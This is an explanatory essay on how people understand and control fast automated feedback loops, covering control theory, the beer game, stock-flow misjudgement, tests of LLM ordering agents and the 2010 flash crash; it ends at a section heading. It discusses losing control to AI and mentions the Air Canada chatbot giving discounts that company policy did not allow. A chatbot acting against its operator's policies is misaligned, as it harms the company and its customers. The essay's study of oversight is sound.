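# Human understanding and control of fast feedback loops in automated systems

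## What feedback loops are and what it takes to control one

In a feedback loop, a system's output affects its next input. A room thermostat is the usual example. It measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and then measures the temperature again after the heating has changed it. Bodies, markets and governments all contain such loops. Engineers study them in control theory. Cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s, extended the study to animals and societies.

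Automation has made many of these loops very fast. Trading programs react to prices that other trading programs moved a moment earlier. Recommendation systems learn from clicks on their own recommendations. An AI agent (a language model connected to tools) plans, acts, observes the result and repeats the cycle. People remain accountable for what these systems do, so it matters how well people can follow and correct them.

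The thermostat uses balancing feedback, which pushes a quantity back towards a target. Engineers call this negative feedback. Reinforcing feedback pushes a quantity further in the direction it is already moving. Engineers call this positive feedback, even when its effects are unwelcome. For example, a microphone held near its own loudspeaker picks up the sound, which comes out louder and goes in again, until the amplifier reaches its limit and the loudspeaker howls. If each pass doubles the signal, ten passes multiply it about a thousandfold.

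A control loop is a feedback loop that serves a goal by repeatedly sensing, deciding and intervening. Two of its properties, delay and gain, matter a great deal. Delay is the time between a change in the system and when a correction based on that change takes effect. Gain is how strongly the controller reacts to a given deviation. A strong correction that arrives late can push the wrong way, because the system has changed by then.

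### Where the person stands

Suppose a bank uses software to block suspicious payments. If the software flags a payment and waits for a clerk to approve the block, there is a human in the loop. If it blocks payments by itself while a clerk watches and can reverse a block, there is a human on the loop. If nobody watches, or nobody could act in time, the human is out of the loop. The only safeguard left may then be a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts or slows the system when a measured quantity passes a limit.

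If the clerk does nothing, the block goes ahead when the human is on the loop but not when the human is in the loop. Speed alone can therefore turn an on-the-loop arrangement into an out-of-the-loop one, even if the clerk's role stays the same, because the money can be gone before the clerk has time to act. Keeping the human in the loop avoids this but slows everything to the clerk's pace, and it still fails if the clerk approves whatever the software proposes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

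Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the loop vocabulary does more harm than good. They distinguish a control loop, in which the person's decision changes what the machine does, from an information loop, in which the person is only told about it, as in "I'll keep you in the loop". A vendor can advertise a control loop but deliver only an information loop. There is also a legal incentive to add a nominal human, because this takes a system outside some protections in European data law that cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues also point out that many decision systems have no return path, so there is no loop for anyone to be in. This objection is weaker for systems whose outputs return as inputs. Their advice to ask what effect the person has, and what evidence there is for that effect, applies to both kinds of system.

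In *Keep humans in the loop*, Mckernon and Shovelain use the phrase much more broadly, counting whole institutions as loops that include customers, workers, managers and voters. They conjecture that people's empathy and power to object keep such institutions from drifting away from human welfare. They illustrate this idea but do not test it.

A person can be present in a loop without being able to follow it. Here, "interpretive control" means the ability to say what a loop is doing, why, and what an intervention would change, early enough to act on the answer. It is not an established technical term. The closest concepts are "situation awareness" in aviation research and "meaningful human control" in the debate on autonomous weapons.

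People can lose interpretive control because the loop finishes before anyone could form a judgement. They can also lose it because there is too much to read. A reviewer who gets 4,000 alerts in an eight-hour shift has about seven seconds for each, even if each case unfolds slowly. Finally, they can lose it because their mental model, their working picture of how the system behaves, is wrong or missing. Many people turn a thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster, but an ordinary on-off heater warms the room no faster and later overheats it. Those people would make the same mistake with more time, so adding a pause button to a system does not correct a wrong mental model.

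### Four conditions of control

Interpretive control is only part of control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that the large literature on losing control to AI rarely establishes what control is. They define it as the ability to choose goals that one can plausibly reach and that would not come about by themselves, and then to reach them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and a lottery winner doesn't control the draw, because they can't win reliably. They call whoever sets the goal (a person, a firm, a research community) the entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach it the system.

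An entity in control must be able to set goals and to change them. A committee does not meet this requirement if it cannot agree on a goal or cannot abandon one that no longer makes sense.

Controlling a feedback loop also requires a working control loop, and each part of that loop can fail separately. Sensing fails when the indicators lag behind events. Decision-making fails when the controller can't decide or can't adapt, and intervention fails when it comes at the wrong time.

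The next condition is requisite variety, which means having enough possible responses to match the disturbances from the environment. Chin and colleagues include how often a system can intervene and how fast it can react, so slowness counts as a lack of variety. They also note that AI can create this shortage by multiplying the disturbances. Without any machine gaining control, judges can lose some of theirs when fake evidence overwhelms a court, as can editors when a journal is flooded with fake submissions.

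Finally, the subsystems' goals must fit with one another and with those of the whole system. Air Canada's chatbot worked in a sense, but towards something the airline had not chosen, because it gave customers discounts that company policy did not allow.

On this account, loss of control does not require superintelligence and has been happening for a long time. The definition covers both a backlogged court and a disempowered humanity, which may seem too broad to a reader worried about AI seizing power. The reply is that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so a loss at a lower level need not spread upwards. That is reasonable, but it does not explain how to tell when losses do spread, which is the harder problem. The meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" also depend on context, so the definition works better as a checklist than as a measurement.

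A more radical objection, which Chin and colleagues take from the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, is that people never command a social system from outside and can only perturb it and see how it responds. Chin and colleagues answer that someone who understands how a system responds, and can reliably get the desired result by perturbing it, is in control in every sense they care about. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "control".

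The four conditions do not include understanding, since people can control some systems without it. Most people, for example, control the temperature of their homes without knowing how a boiler works. Cybernetics has a theorem about whether control requires understanding, but people often cite it as proving more than it does.

### Does a controller need a model?

The British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated the law of requisite variety in the 1950s, based on a counting argument. Suppose there are 12 possible disturbances and 3 possible responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. However the controller chooses, it has to use at least one response against 4 or more disturbances, which lead to at least 4 different outcomes. In general, with *D* disturbances and *R* responses, there are at least *D*/*R* distinct outcomes, so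 holding the outcome to a single value requires at least as many responses as disturbances.

The law depends on the assumption that different disturbances need different responses. A roof is an exception, because it protects against rain, hail and snow in the same way. Where the assumption holds, a supervisor who can only let a machine run or stop it has enough control only if stopping is an acceptable response to nearly everything that can go wrong. That may be true of a factory press, but it is not true of an aircraft in flight.

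Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* describes a later, stronger version of requisite variety, in which the regulator needs enough responses and must also be, or contain, a representation of what it regulates. The law comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). In that paper, the system is in some state *S*, the regulator produces a response *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. An optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log p(*z*), which measures how scattered they are and is zero when the same outcome occurs every time.

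To prove this, suppose that in the same state the regulator sometimes gives a response leading to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one leading to *z*₂. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution more lopsided and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Every response an optimal regulator gives to a particular state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep one of those responses and drop the rest. This leaves a rule *R* = *h*(*S*) that assigns one response to each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

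That is a weak sense of "model". Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators may do just as well without being models, but call these unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, is much more critical, objecting that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, and that a device that merely copied its input to its output would count as modelling the system. Even with repairs, the theorem shows only that a simple optimal regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out the state and then acted on it, which doesn't establish what happens inside the regulator.

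Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the 1970 proof does not establish the claim in its title, and they mention the many simulated creatures that do their tasks without any apparent model. They prove a different result, which can be illustrated with a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. If there is some set of joint states of thermostat and room, all within that range, which the pair never leaves once in it, then an observer can consistently interpret the thermostat's internal states as "beliefs" about the room, updated by its sensor. This result applies to every good regulator, but the beliefs are attributed by the observer and may be trivial.

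None of these theorems is about human understanding. A nurse who reads a dose off a chart satisfies Conant and Ashby's theorem without knowing any pharmacology, and when a machine does the regulating, any model may be entirely in the machine. The nearest thing to an argument that supervisors need understanding comes from Wentworth's repaired version, in which information arrives in stages and later information may pose any of a wide range of problems. An optimal regulator that stores no more than it must then has to keep a full estimate of the system's state, because it may need any part of that estimate later. Someone supervising a complicated machine is in roughly the same position, because they don't know which emergency will come. People are not optimal regulators, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that supervisors need a mental model to handle unforeseen faults, even if a chart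 is enough for known ones.

A less famous passage in Conant and Ashby's paper is more relevant to oversight. It compares regulation that responds to errors with regulation that responds to their causes. A reflex in a cow's brain generates heat, but only after the cow's blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin detect cold air directly, so when ice-cold air is driven past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first. Responding to causes can in principle hold an outcome perfectly steady, which is impossible for a regulator that waits for an error. An overseer who steps in only once damage is visible is like the reflex in the brain. To do better, the overseer has to watch causes, and has to know something about the system to choose which ones.

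### The dispute of 1960

A public debate began in the journal *Science* over whether people would have that knowledge in time. Automation was spreading quickly. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, counts seven general-purpose digital machines in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, thought the public was wrong to be reassured by the idea that a machine can only do what somebody built it to do.

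Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, granted that people can probably understand any machine they make eventually, but warned that if understanding takes longer than the machine takes to act, human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before stopping. An operator with the power to stop the machine also needs information, because human action is itself a feedback process. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. In his industrial example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This loop is fast only compared with how quickly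 the owner gets information.

Wiener cited IBM's checkers program as evidence that machines could surprise their makers. The program adjusted its own strategy from the record of past games and could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel replied that September. In the passages that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he insists that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, unless it malfunctions, puts out nothing that people have not put in. He says its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

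Samuel could be entirely right about where a machine's purposes come from without refuting Wiener, whose argument is about when people find out what those purposes lead to. Someone who writes a multiplication program supplies the method without learning the product of two large numbers, and writing his program did not teach Samuel which moves would beat him. His reply works as an answer to people who expected machines to rebel, and as a claim about responsibility. It would answer Wiener only if knowing the instructions meant knowing their consequences in time.

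Wiener's argument also has a weakness. It shows that criticism can come too late, but not how often it will. It applies to machines that are fast, are hard to interrupt and have irreversible effects, and builders can often avoid at least one of these properties. Where they cannot, Wiener advised being quite sure that the purpose put into the machine is the one we really want.

Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) judged the fears largely unjustified and objected to blaming computers for human failings. This is testimony from someone with a stake in the matter about how things had gone by 1981, and it does not address the mechanism.

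Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, had already reached the opposite conclusion. He quoted Wiener's warning and declared the situation "now upon us", citing the target-selection systems used in Vietnam. Teams of programmers had built such systems over years and then moved on, leaving no person or small group who understood the whole. Decisions then followed rules that nobody knew explicitly, and nobody dared change the rules for fear of breaking the system. The problem he described was more the lack of a mental model than a lack of time, so slowing the machines down would not have solved it.

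He also reported an accident that fits both sides of the 1960 dispute. On 11 September 1971, a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once. The error was human, as Samuel would have said, and no one could correct it before the balloons were lost.

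## Why late correction fails and why people misjudge delay

Nobody could correct the balloon error once it had happened, but most loops allow corrections. Simple arithmetic shows when a late correction does harm and what a controller must keep track of to avoid that harm. In experiments going back to the 1970s, people often fail to keep track of this, even without time pressure.

### The arithmetic of a late correction

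Let *x* be the deviation from a target, for example how many degrees too warm a room is. In each cycle a controller subtracts a fraction *k* of the deviation, which is the gain. If the controller's information is *d* cycles old, the deviation develops like this:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Suppose the deviation starts at 100 and the gain is 0.5. Without delay, the deviation halves each cycle, to 50, 25, 12.5 and so on.

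With a delay of three cycles, the same gain produces growing swings. The deviation stays at 100 up to cycle 3, because the controller is still working from readings taken before the disturbance. It falls to 50 in cycle 4 and to zero in cycle 5. The controller should now stop, but its reading is still 100, so it keeps subtracting until the deviation is −125 in cycle 8. It then overcorrects in the other direction, and the deviation reaches 150 in cycle 15, −178 in cycle 22 and 209 in cycle 29. The only disturbance was the one at the start, and the controller caused the swings that followed.

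Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, worked out exactly when such a loop settles:

0 < k < 2·sin(π / (2(2d+1)))

| Delay *d* (cycles) | Gain must stay below | Successive extremes from 100 when *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100, then a steady fall without overshoot |
| 1 | 1 | 100, −25, 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 100, −75, 56 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 100, −125, 150, −178 |

For a long delay of d cycles, the highest gain at which the loop stays stable is close to π/(2d), so doubling the delay roughly halves that limit. At a delay of 100 cycles, the limit is about 0.016. A delay of 100 cycles is modest for a person watching a fast machine, since some trading programs run thousands of cycles before anyone could press a key.

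A slow supervisor of a fast loop can respond to this by making smaller corrections. With a delay of three cycles and a gain of 0.1, the deviation of 100 shrinks without overshoot, but it takes 12 cycles to fall to a quarter of its size, compared with two for the undelayed controller with a gain of 0.5. If that is too slow, the supervisor can leave the fast corrections to a machine and make only the slower decisions, such as what the target should be. Or someone can slow the loop, so that the same delay in seconds lasts fewer cycles.

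A controller can also cope with delay by counting the corrections that the readings do not show yet. With the same three-cycle delay, the first reading of 100 arrives in cycle 3, and the controller orders a correction of 50. In cycle 4 the reading is still 100, but a controller that keeps track of its last correction can treat the remaining deviation as 50 and order only 25 more. The deviation then goes to 50, 25 and 12.5 in cycles 4, 5 and 6, as it would without delay but three cycles later. This lets the controller use as high a gain as it could without delay. But it must record its corrections and predict how the system will respond, so it needs a model in a fuller sense than Conant and Ashby's. It still can't correct a new disturbance until the delay has passed.

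Unlike this loop, real ones have several interacting quantities, and their swings stop growing when they hit some limit, such as an empty warehouse or a heater that is fully on. The exact thresholds therefore won't carry over to a hospital or a market, but the trade-off between delay and gain still applies, and it still helps to remember what one has already done.

### The beer game

The beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management, tests whether people remember this. Each team runs a supply chain with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player fills incoming orders and decides how much to order from the next player up. Orders take time to travel up the chain and beer takes time to travel down, so players usually wait about four weeks for the beer they order, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week,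 and each case a player owes but can't deliver costs $1. Everyone puts a dollar into a pot, and the team with the lowest total cost takes it.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), published in *Management Science* two years later, analysed how people play this game. The simulated customers were easy to serve because their orders changed only once, rising from four cases a week to eight in week 5. The players did not know this in advance, only the retailers saw the customers' orders, and the rules forbade talking.

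Sterman collected 48 games over four years but kept only 11, because the players' handwritten records in the others contained too many errors. The 11 games had 44 players, from undergraduates to senior executives. The average team's costs were $2,028. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, using no more information than the players had, would have cost $204. The comparison probably makes the players look slightly better than they were, because the worst games tended to have the most errors in their records and were excluded.

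Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, yet the average retailer's orders peaked at 15 cases a week, the wholesaler's at 19, the distributor's at 27 and the factory's at 32. Researchers call this growth in swings along the supply chain the bullwhip effect. When stocks ran out, players kept increasing their orders, and then the deliveries all arrived at once. Although nothing outside the game was cycling, orders and stocks rose and fell about every 21 weeks.

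To find out why, Sterman fitted each player's decisions to a rule:

orders = expected demand + α·(S′ − S − β·SL)

Here *S* is the player's stock, less any backlog, and *S′* is the player's target. *SL* is the supply line, the beer ordered but not yet received. α is the gain. β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account, so a player with β = 1 counts all of it and one with β = 0 ignores each order until it arrives. Sterman compares a player with β = 0 to a diner who is still hungry and so orders another dinner every time the waiter passes.

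The best settings were α = 1 and β = 1. This fits the arithmetic, because someone who counts the whole supply line can safely close the whole gap at once. The players' average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of the supply line.

Two of the factories show the difference. The player running team Grizzly's factory ordered 65% of the gap every week and ignored the supply line. Beer took three weeks to make, so this player had ordered roughly the same beer three times before any of it arrived. In the formula above, an order that changes the stock three weeks later corresponds to *d* = 2, for which the limit on the gain is 0.62. Orders rose to 50 cases a week, and stock later reached 69 unwanted cases. The player running the Suds factory received orders that varied even more, but counted the whole supply line and corrected 35% of the gap. This player's orders varied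 less than the incoming orders.

The average player's gain was 0.26, below the formula's limit of 0.45 for a four-week delay, so one such player with a reliable supplier would probably have settled down eventually. But four players were linked in a supply chain, and each passed on a bigger swing in orders than they received. When a supplier ran out of beer, the delay also grew, which lowered the limit just as players were ordering most aggressively.

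Afterwards, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had been ordering. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. They blamed the customers, and some refused to believe the real numbers when they saw them. Many said that better forecasts of demand would have helped. This is worrying because people who supervise a loop and blame something outside it will look for a better forecast when they should be changing how they correct.

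Ordering extra could be a reasonable response to not knowing customer demand, and that ignorance may make the swings in orders worse, but the swings occur even without it. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player the distribution of customer demand and removed the usual business reasons for irregular orders, such as batching and price changes. The swings still grew along the chain.

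A better objection is that Sterman's players were beginners. They played only once, for about 36 simulated weeks in a 90-minute session. Fu and Gonzalez had people play the game repeatedly and found, in two experiments, that performance improved significantly with practice. They take this as evidence against the view that people lack the mental ability for such tasks, and they seem right. But people still do badly the first time, and these players practised under ideal conditions, with the same game restarting from the same position. A manager whose stock overshoots in spring must wait a year to try again, and by then the suppliers and customers will have changed.

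### Judging what accumulates

Delay in a loop often comes from a backlog. If reviewers clear 400 cases a day and 2,000 are waiting, a new case waits five days. Anyone who misjudges how the backlog will change therefore misjudges the delay. If 500 new cases arrive each day, the backlog grows by 100 a day. If management cuts arrivals to 450, the backlog grows half as fast, but it and the wait still keep growing.

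A backlog is what researchers call a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down. The amounts entering and leaving it are called flows. A stock rises whenever the inflow exceeds the outflow, as water does in a bathtub. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) found that many highly educated people get this simple rule wrong.

In one study, 173 graduate students, mostly from MIT, saw a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. Almost everyone could say when the most people entered (96%) and when the most left (95%). Only 44% could say when the most people were inside the store, and only 31% when the fewest were. Finding when the store was fullest needs no calculation. It was fullest at minute 13, because more people entered than left until then, and more left than entered afterward. The most common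 wrong answer was minute 8, when the store was filling fastest. All the students had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

People assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its flow, which Cronin and colleagues call the correlation heuristic. In another experiment, 282 students each saw one of eight simple flow patterns and drew the resulting number of people in the store. Just over half got the shape right. Of the wrong drawings, 71% copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. Someone who thinks this way will conclude that the worst is over once the inflow starts to fall, perhaps long before the backlog peaks.

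Much of the paper tests other explanations for the result. Students did about as badly with a graph covering only 12 minutes. Presenting the numbers as a table or in sentences didn't help. A bar chart may have helped, since 69% of those who saw one found the minute when the store was fullest, against 52% of those who saw a line graph. Cronin and colleagues treat that difference as only marginally significant, but groups of about 60 people are too small to rule out a real effect. Replacing the store with a bathtub or two moving cars made no clear difference, but this test had just 47 participants across three versions and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

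Their test of motivation is more convincing. Thirty-two undergraduates could leave as soon as they had answered everything correctly, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16% found the fullest minute. The students then learned which of their answers were wrong and tried again, and by the sixth attempt 81% had found it. A few still had wrong answers when the hour ended. The students had time, a reason to try and quick feedback, yet most needed several attempts to find an answer they could have read off the graph.

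In another experiment, 37 students first did a warm-up exercise about a store that started empty, with ten people entering and five leaving every minute. They had to write down how many people were inside after each minute. Eighteen got this wrong, and most of them wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. The warm-up seems to have helped a little with the next problem, where 27% correctly identified the minute when the most people were inside, compared with 8% of a similar group that hadn't done the warm-up.

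So the way a problem is posed does matter, and later research has developed this point. In *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, people who first had to make a forecast from the graph then made better decisions, while people who only read values off it did not. Teaching also helps. *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?*, a study from India, cites earlier experiments in which a course in system dynamics, or practice with a simulation, significantly reduced reliance on the correlation heuristic.

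It is less clear what people learn from such practice. *Experience in a Climate Microworld* suggests that they may learn only surface features of the problem, such as its cover story and the usual range of its numbers, and not how stocks work in general. If so, someone who has practised on carbon dioxide will be no better at managing a queue of fraud alerts. Overall, people seem to make this error by default, but they can overcome it with the right prompt or some training. Control room designers can help by displaying the backlog and its projected course directly, but a supervisor who faces an unfamiliar system and sees only the flows may still misjudge it.

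### Simulated communities and exponential growth

The department store has one stock, and nothing that happens inside affects how many people enter. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied how people manage much more complex systems. His book *The Logic of Failure* (1989) describes Tanaland, a computer model of an imaginary region in East Africa, where 12 participants had dictatorial powers to help the inhabitants. They typically improved medical care and the food supply, and for some years things went well. But the population was growing exponentially and the food supply only linearly, which led to a famine that became visible years after the births that caused it.

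In a larger study, 48 participants each served as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town of about 3,700 people, for ten simulated years over eight two-hour sessions. Some ran the town well and others ruined it. The successful mayors asked more often why things happened and checked whether their measures had worked. The unsuccessful ones jumped from one problem to another and tended to treat a measure as finished once they had ordered it.

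This material is rich, but it is not very clean evidence. Nobody knew the best way to run Lohhausen, so the researchers had to decide what counted as success, and each mayor governed only once. Dörner also reported that intelligence test scores did not predict who would do well, which suggested that these tasks draw on a quite separate ability. Later work has not supported this. A meta-analysis by Stadler and colleagues, *Complex Problem Solving and Intelligence* (2015), found an average correlation of about 0.43 between intelligence and performance on such tasks.

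Dörner and Ulrike Reichert ran a much simpler experiment that comes closer to the arithmetic above. Participants had to bring a supermarket's cold store to the right temperature by hand after its automatic control had failed. They had one dial and one thermometer, and the temperature responded to the dial only after a delay. Many turned the dial hard one way, saw no effect, turned it further, and then had to turn it sharply back when the temperature overshot the target. Some came up with odd theories, such as that certain numbers on the dial had special effects. They had the same trouble as the players of the beer game, even though their task involved no supply chain or other people.

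People also underestimate reinforcing feedback, as Tanaland's population illustrates. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue a series by intuition from its first few values. One series was a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so after five more years the index should be around 22,000. Most people's answers were far too low, and Wagenaar and Sagaria report that it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

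The way growth is described also affects how well people judge it. *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) found that people made much smaller errors when they were told an epidemic's doubling time than when they were told its daily growth rate. Growth of 26% a day is the same as doubling every three days, but doublings are far easier to count in one's head. This helps only if someone has noticed that the growth is exponential and worked out the doubling time, which may be the hard part in a new system.

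Exponential growth and delay are especially dangerous together. Suppose a quantity doubles every three days and any countermeasure takes nine days to work. The quantity will grow eightfold before the countermeasure takes effect, so if the most one can tolerate is 100, one has to act when it reaches 12.5. Someone who extends the last three days' increase in a straight line would expect about 31 nine days later and see no reason to hurry.

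In such a case, gentle correction also fails. The formula above assumed that a deviation stays constant if nobody corrects it. If it grows by a fraction *g* in every cycle, the gain must be larger than *g* to keep up, while the delay still limits how large the gain can be. The minimum gain reaches the maximum when *g* equals 1/*d*. With a delay of three cycles, a controller that reacts only to its old readings cannot hold a quantity that grows by a third or more per cycle, whatever its gain. A supervisor in that position has to shorten the delay, slow the growth or act before a deviation is visible.

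### Giving the same tasks to language models

If people are bad at allowing for delay, a machine may be better suited to such decisions. An ordinary ordering program handles the beer game easily, since counting the supply line takes one line of code. Companies are now also trying language models, which can read news reports as well as stock levels, and researchers have been giving these models the tests that people failed.

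The early results were poor. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a range of stock-keeping problems. Two, including GPT-4.1, avoided the usual human biases when they only had to choose an order for a single period, but even these did badly at preventing the bullwhip effect.

Newer models do much better. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi et al., 2026) compared models playing all four roles with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. GPT-4o mini, an older model, incurred roughly twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, were 77% lower.

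Those are averages, and a single run can be much worse. Long and colleagues ran the same game 30 times, with the same customers and the same instructions. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed from run to run, but the differences grew along the chain towards the factory and over time. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip". A small difference in one order changes the stocks and backlogs that all later decisions start from, and the delays let it spread before anyone reacts.

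Letting the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer made the orders no steadier, which suggests that random noise in the answers is not the main cause. The models lacked a stable policy and made familiar mistakes, such as overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer already on its way. A fixed budget that no order could exceed worked better, cutting GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%. Further training on simulated supply chains made the agents more reliable still. Surprisingly, giving the agents data on the beer already on its way brought little benefit and often made the swings worse, so they evidently did not use the data properly.

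*Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?* reports a pilot study with a different task, in which ChatGPT agents and people each steered a two-stage production process for 25 simulated days. The agents did better than the people, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule that properly accounted for the work already in the process.

The most recent test uses language models from the autumn of 2026. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) ran a version of the beer game in which goods from an overseas factory pass through a port. They could estimate how much of the supply line each model counted, as Sterman had done for his players. As a rough stand-in for people, they also ran a supply chain that used an ordering rule with the average settings of Sterman's players.

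| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Share of the supply line counted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule that counts the whole supply line | 593 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 27% at most |
| Rule with the settings of Sterman's players | 1,284 | 34% |

All four models did better than the stand-in for people but worse than the simple rule. Three of them counted far more of the supply line than Sterman's players had. Sonnet 5.5 counted less, and in two of the four roles it ordered more when more was already on its way.

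Joo and colleagues then added a warning that a typhoon might close the port. The warning came a week before the expected landfall, gave a 50% chance of closure, and was updated four days later. Goods took four days to arrive, so only orders from the first two days of the warning could arrive before the port shut. The sensible response was for the importer to order a little extra at once and for everyone else to carry on as before. A simple rule that did this saved a small amount on average.

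The warning raised the average costs of all four model-run chains. The increase could be due to chance for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, but for the two Claude models costs rose in all ten demand sequences. Three of the four chains ordered about two to four times the extra stock needed to cover the expected shortage, and their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, although the port did not supply them directly. Sonnet 5.5 placed only 27% of its extra orders in the two days when they could still help. Its importer then kept ordering more than usual while the port was closed. Meanwhile, its wholesaler drained the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled on the path where the warning proved right.

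These models had little time to reason, and they were tested on one wording of the instructions and only ten sequences of demand, so the ranking could well change with other settings. But the experiment shows that a model can handle the delay well in calm conditions and misjudge it as soon as a warning arrives, when a supervisor would be most tempted to leave the ordering to it. Joo and colleagues suggest that before a firm hands over its ordering, it should check whether the agent orders less when more is already on the way, and test it on false alarms, which accounted for between 44% and 90% of the models' losses.

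## When fast machines react to one another in trading and war

In the beer game, four players who could not see each other's plans produced swings that none of them wanted, even with a simulated week between orders. Trading programs cannot see each other's plans either, and they may have only thousandths of a second between orders. The best-documented case is the crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour.

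### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. A futures contract commits two parties to a later trade at a price agreed now. One E-mini was worth about $50,000, and the contract traded only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the day in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

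Bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast it was selling.

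This rule is reasonable if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began selling what they had bought, often to each other. In 14 seconds near the bottom of the crash, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This "hot potato" trading, as the regulators called it, raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

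A rough calculation shows how strong this reinforcing loop may have been. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports that an average of about 99 contracts traded per second over the previous three days. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and needed more than two hours to finish. Instead, it sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,600 a minute.

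If all other trading had stayed at its usual level, and each contract the fund sold had changed hands *m* times within a minute, every sale would have caused 0.09·*m* more sales in the next minute. The selling would have settled at a higher rate if *m* was below about 11, and kept accelerating if *m* was above that. With *m* = 9, it would have settled at about 2,800 contracts a minute, close to the actual figure. But the program would also have sold about that fast without any hot potato trading if panic had raised everyone else's trading fivefold, so the volume alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

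By 2:45:28, buyers' outstanding orders for the E-mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds because further trades would have moved the price too far too quickly. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders were filled until the market reopened with an auction. The price then steadied and soon began to recover.

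The pause applied only to the futures. Many firms that normally traded individual shares had set their programs to stop when prices moved suddenly, so that staff could check what was happening. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped that most of the buyers disappeared. Some shares then sold at placeholder bids of one cent, which nobody had expected to use. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices had recovered by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades.

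Nobody could have diagnosed the problem during the five-second pause. The safeguard worked because the exchange had decided in advance that pausing was an acceptable response to almost any sudden fall, whatever the cause.

### Ten years of explanations

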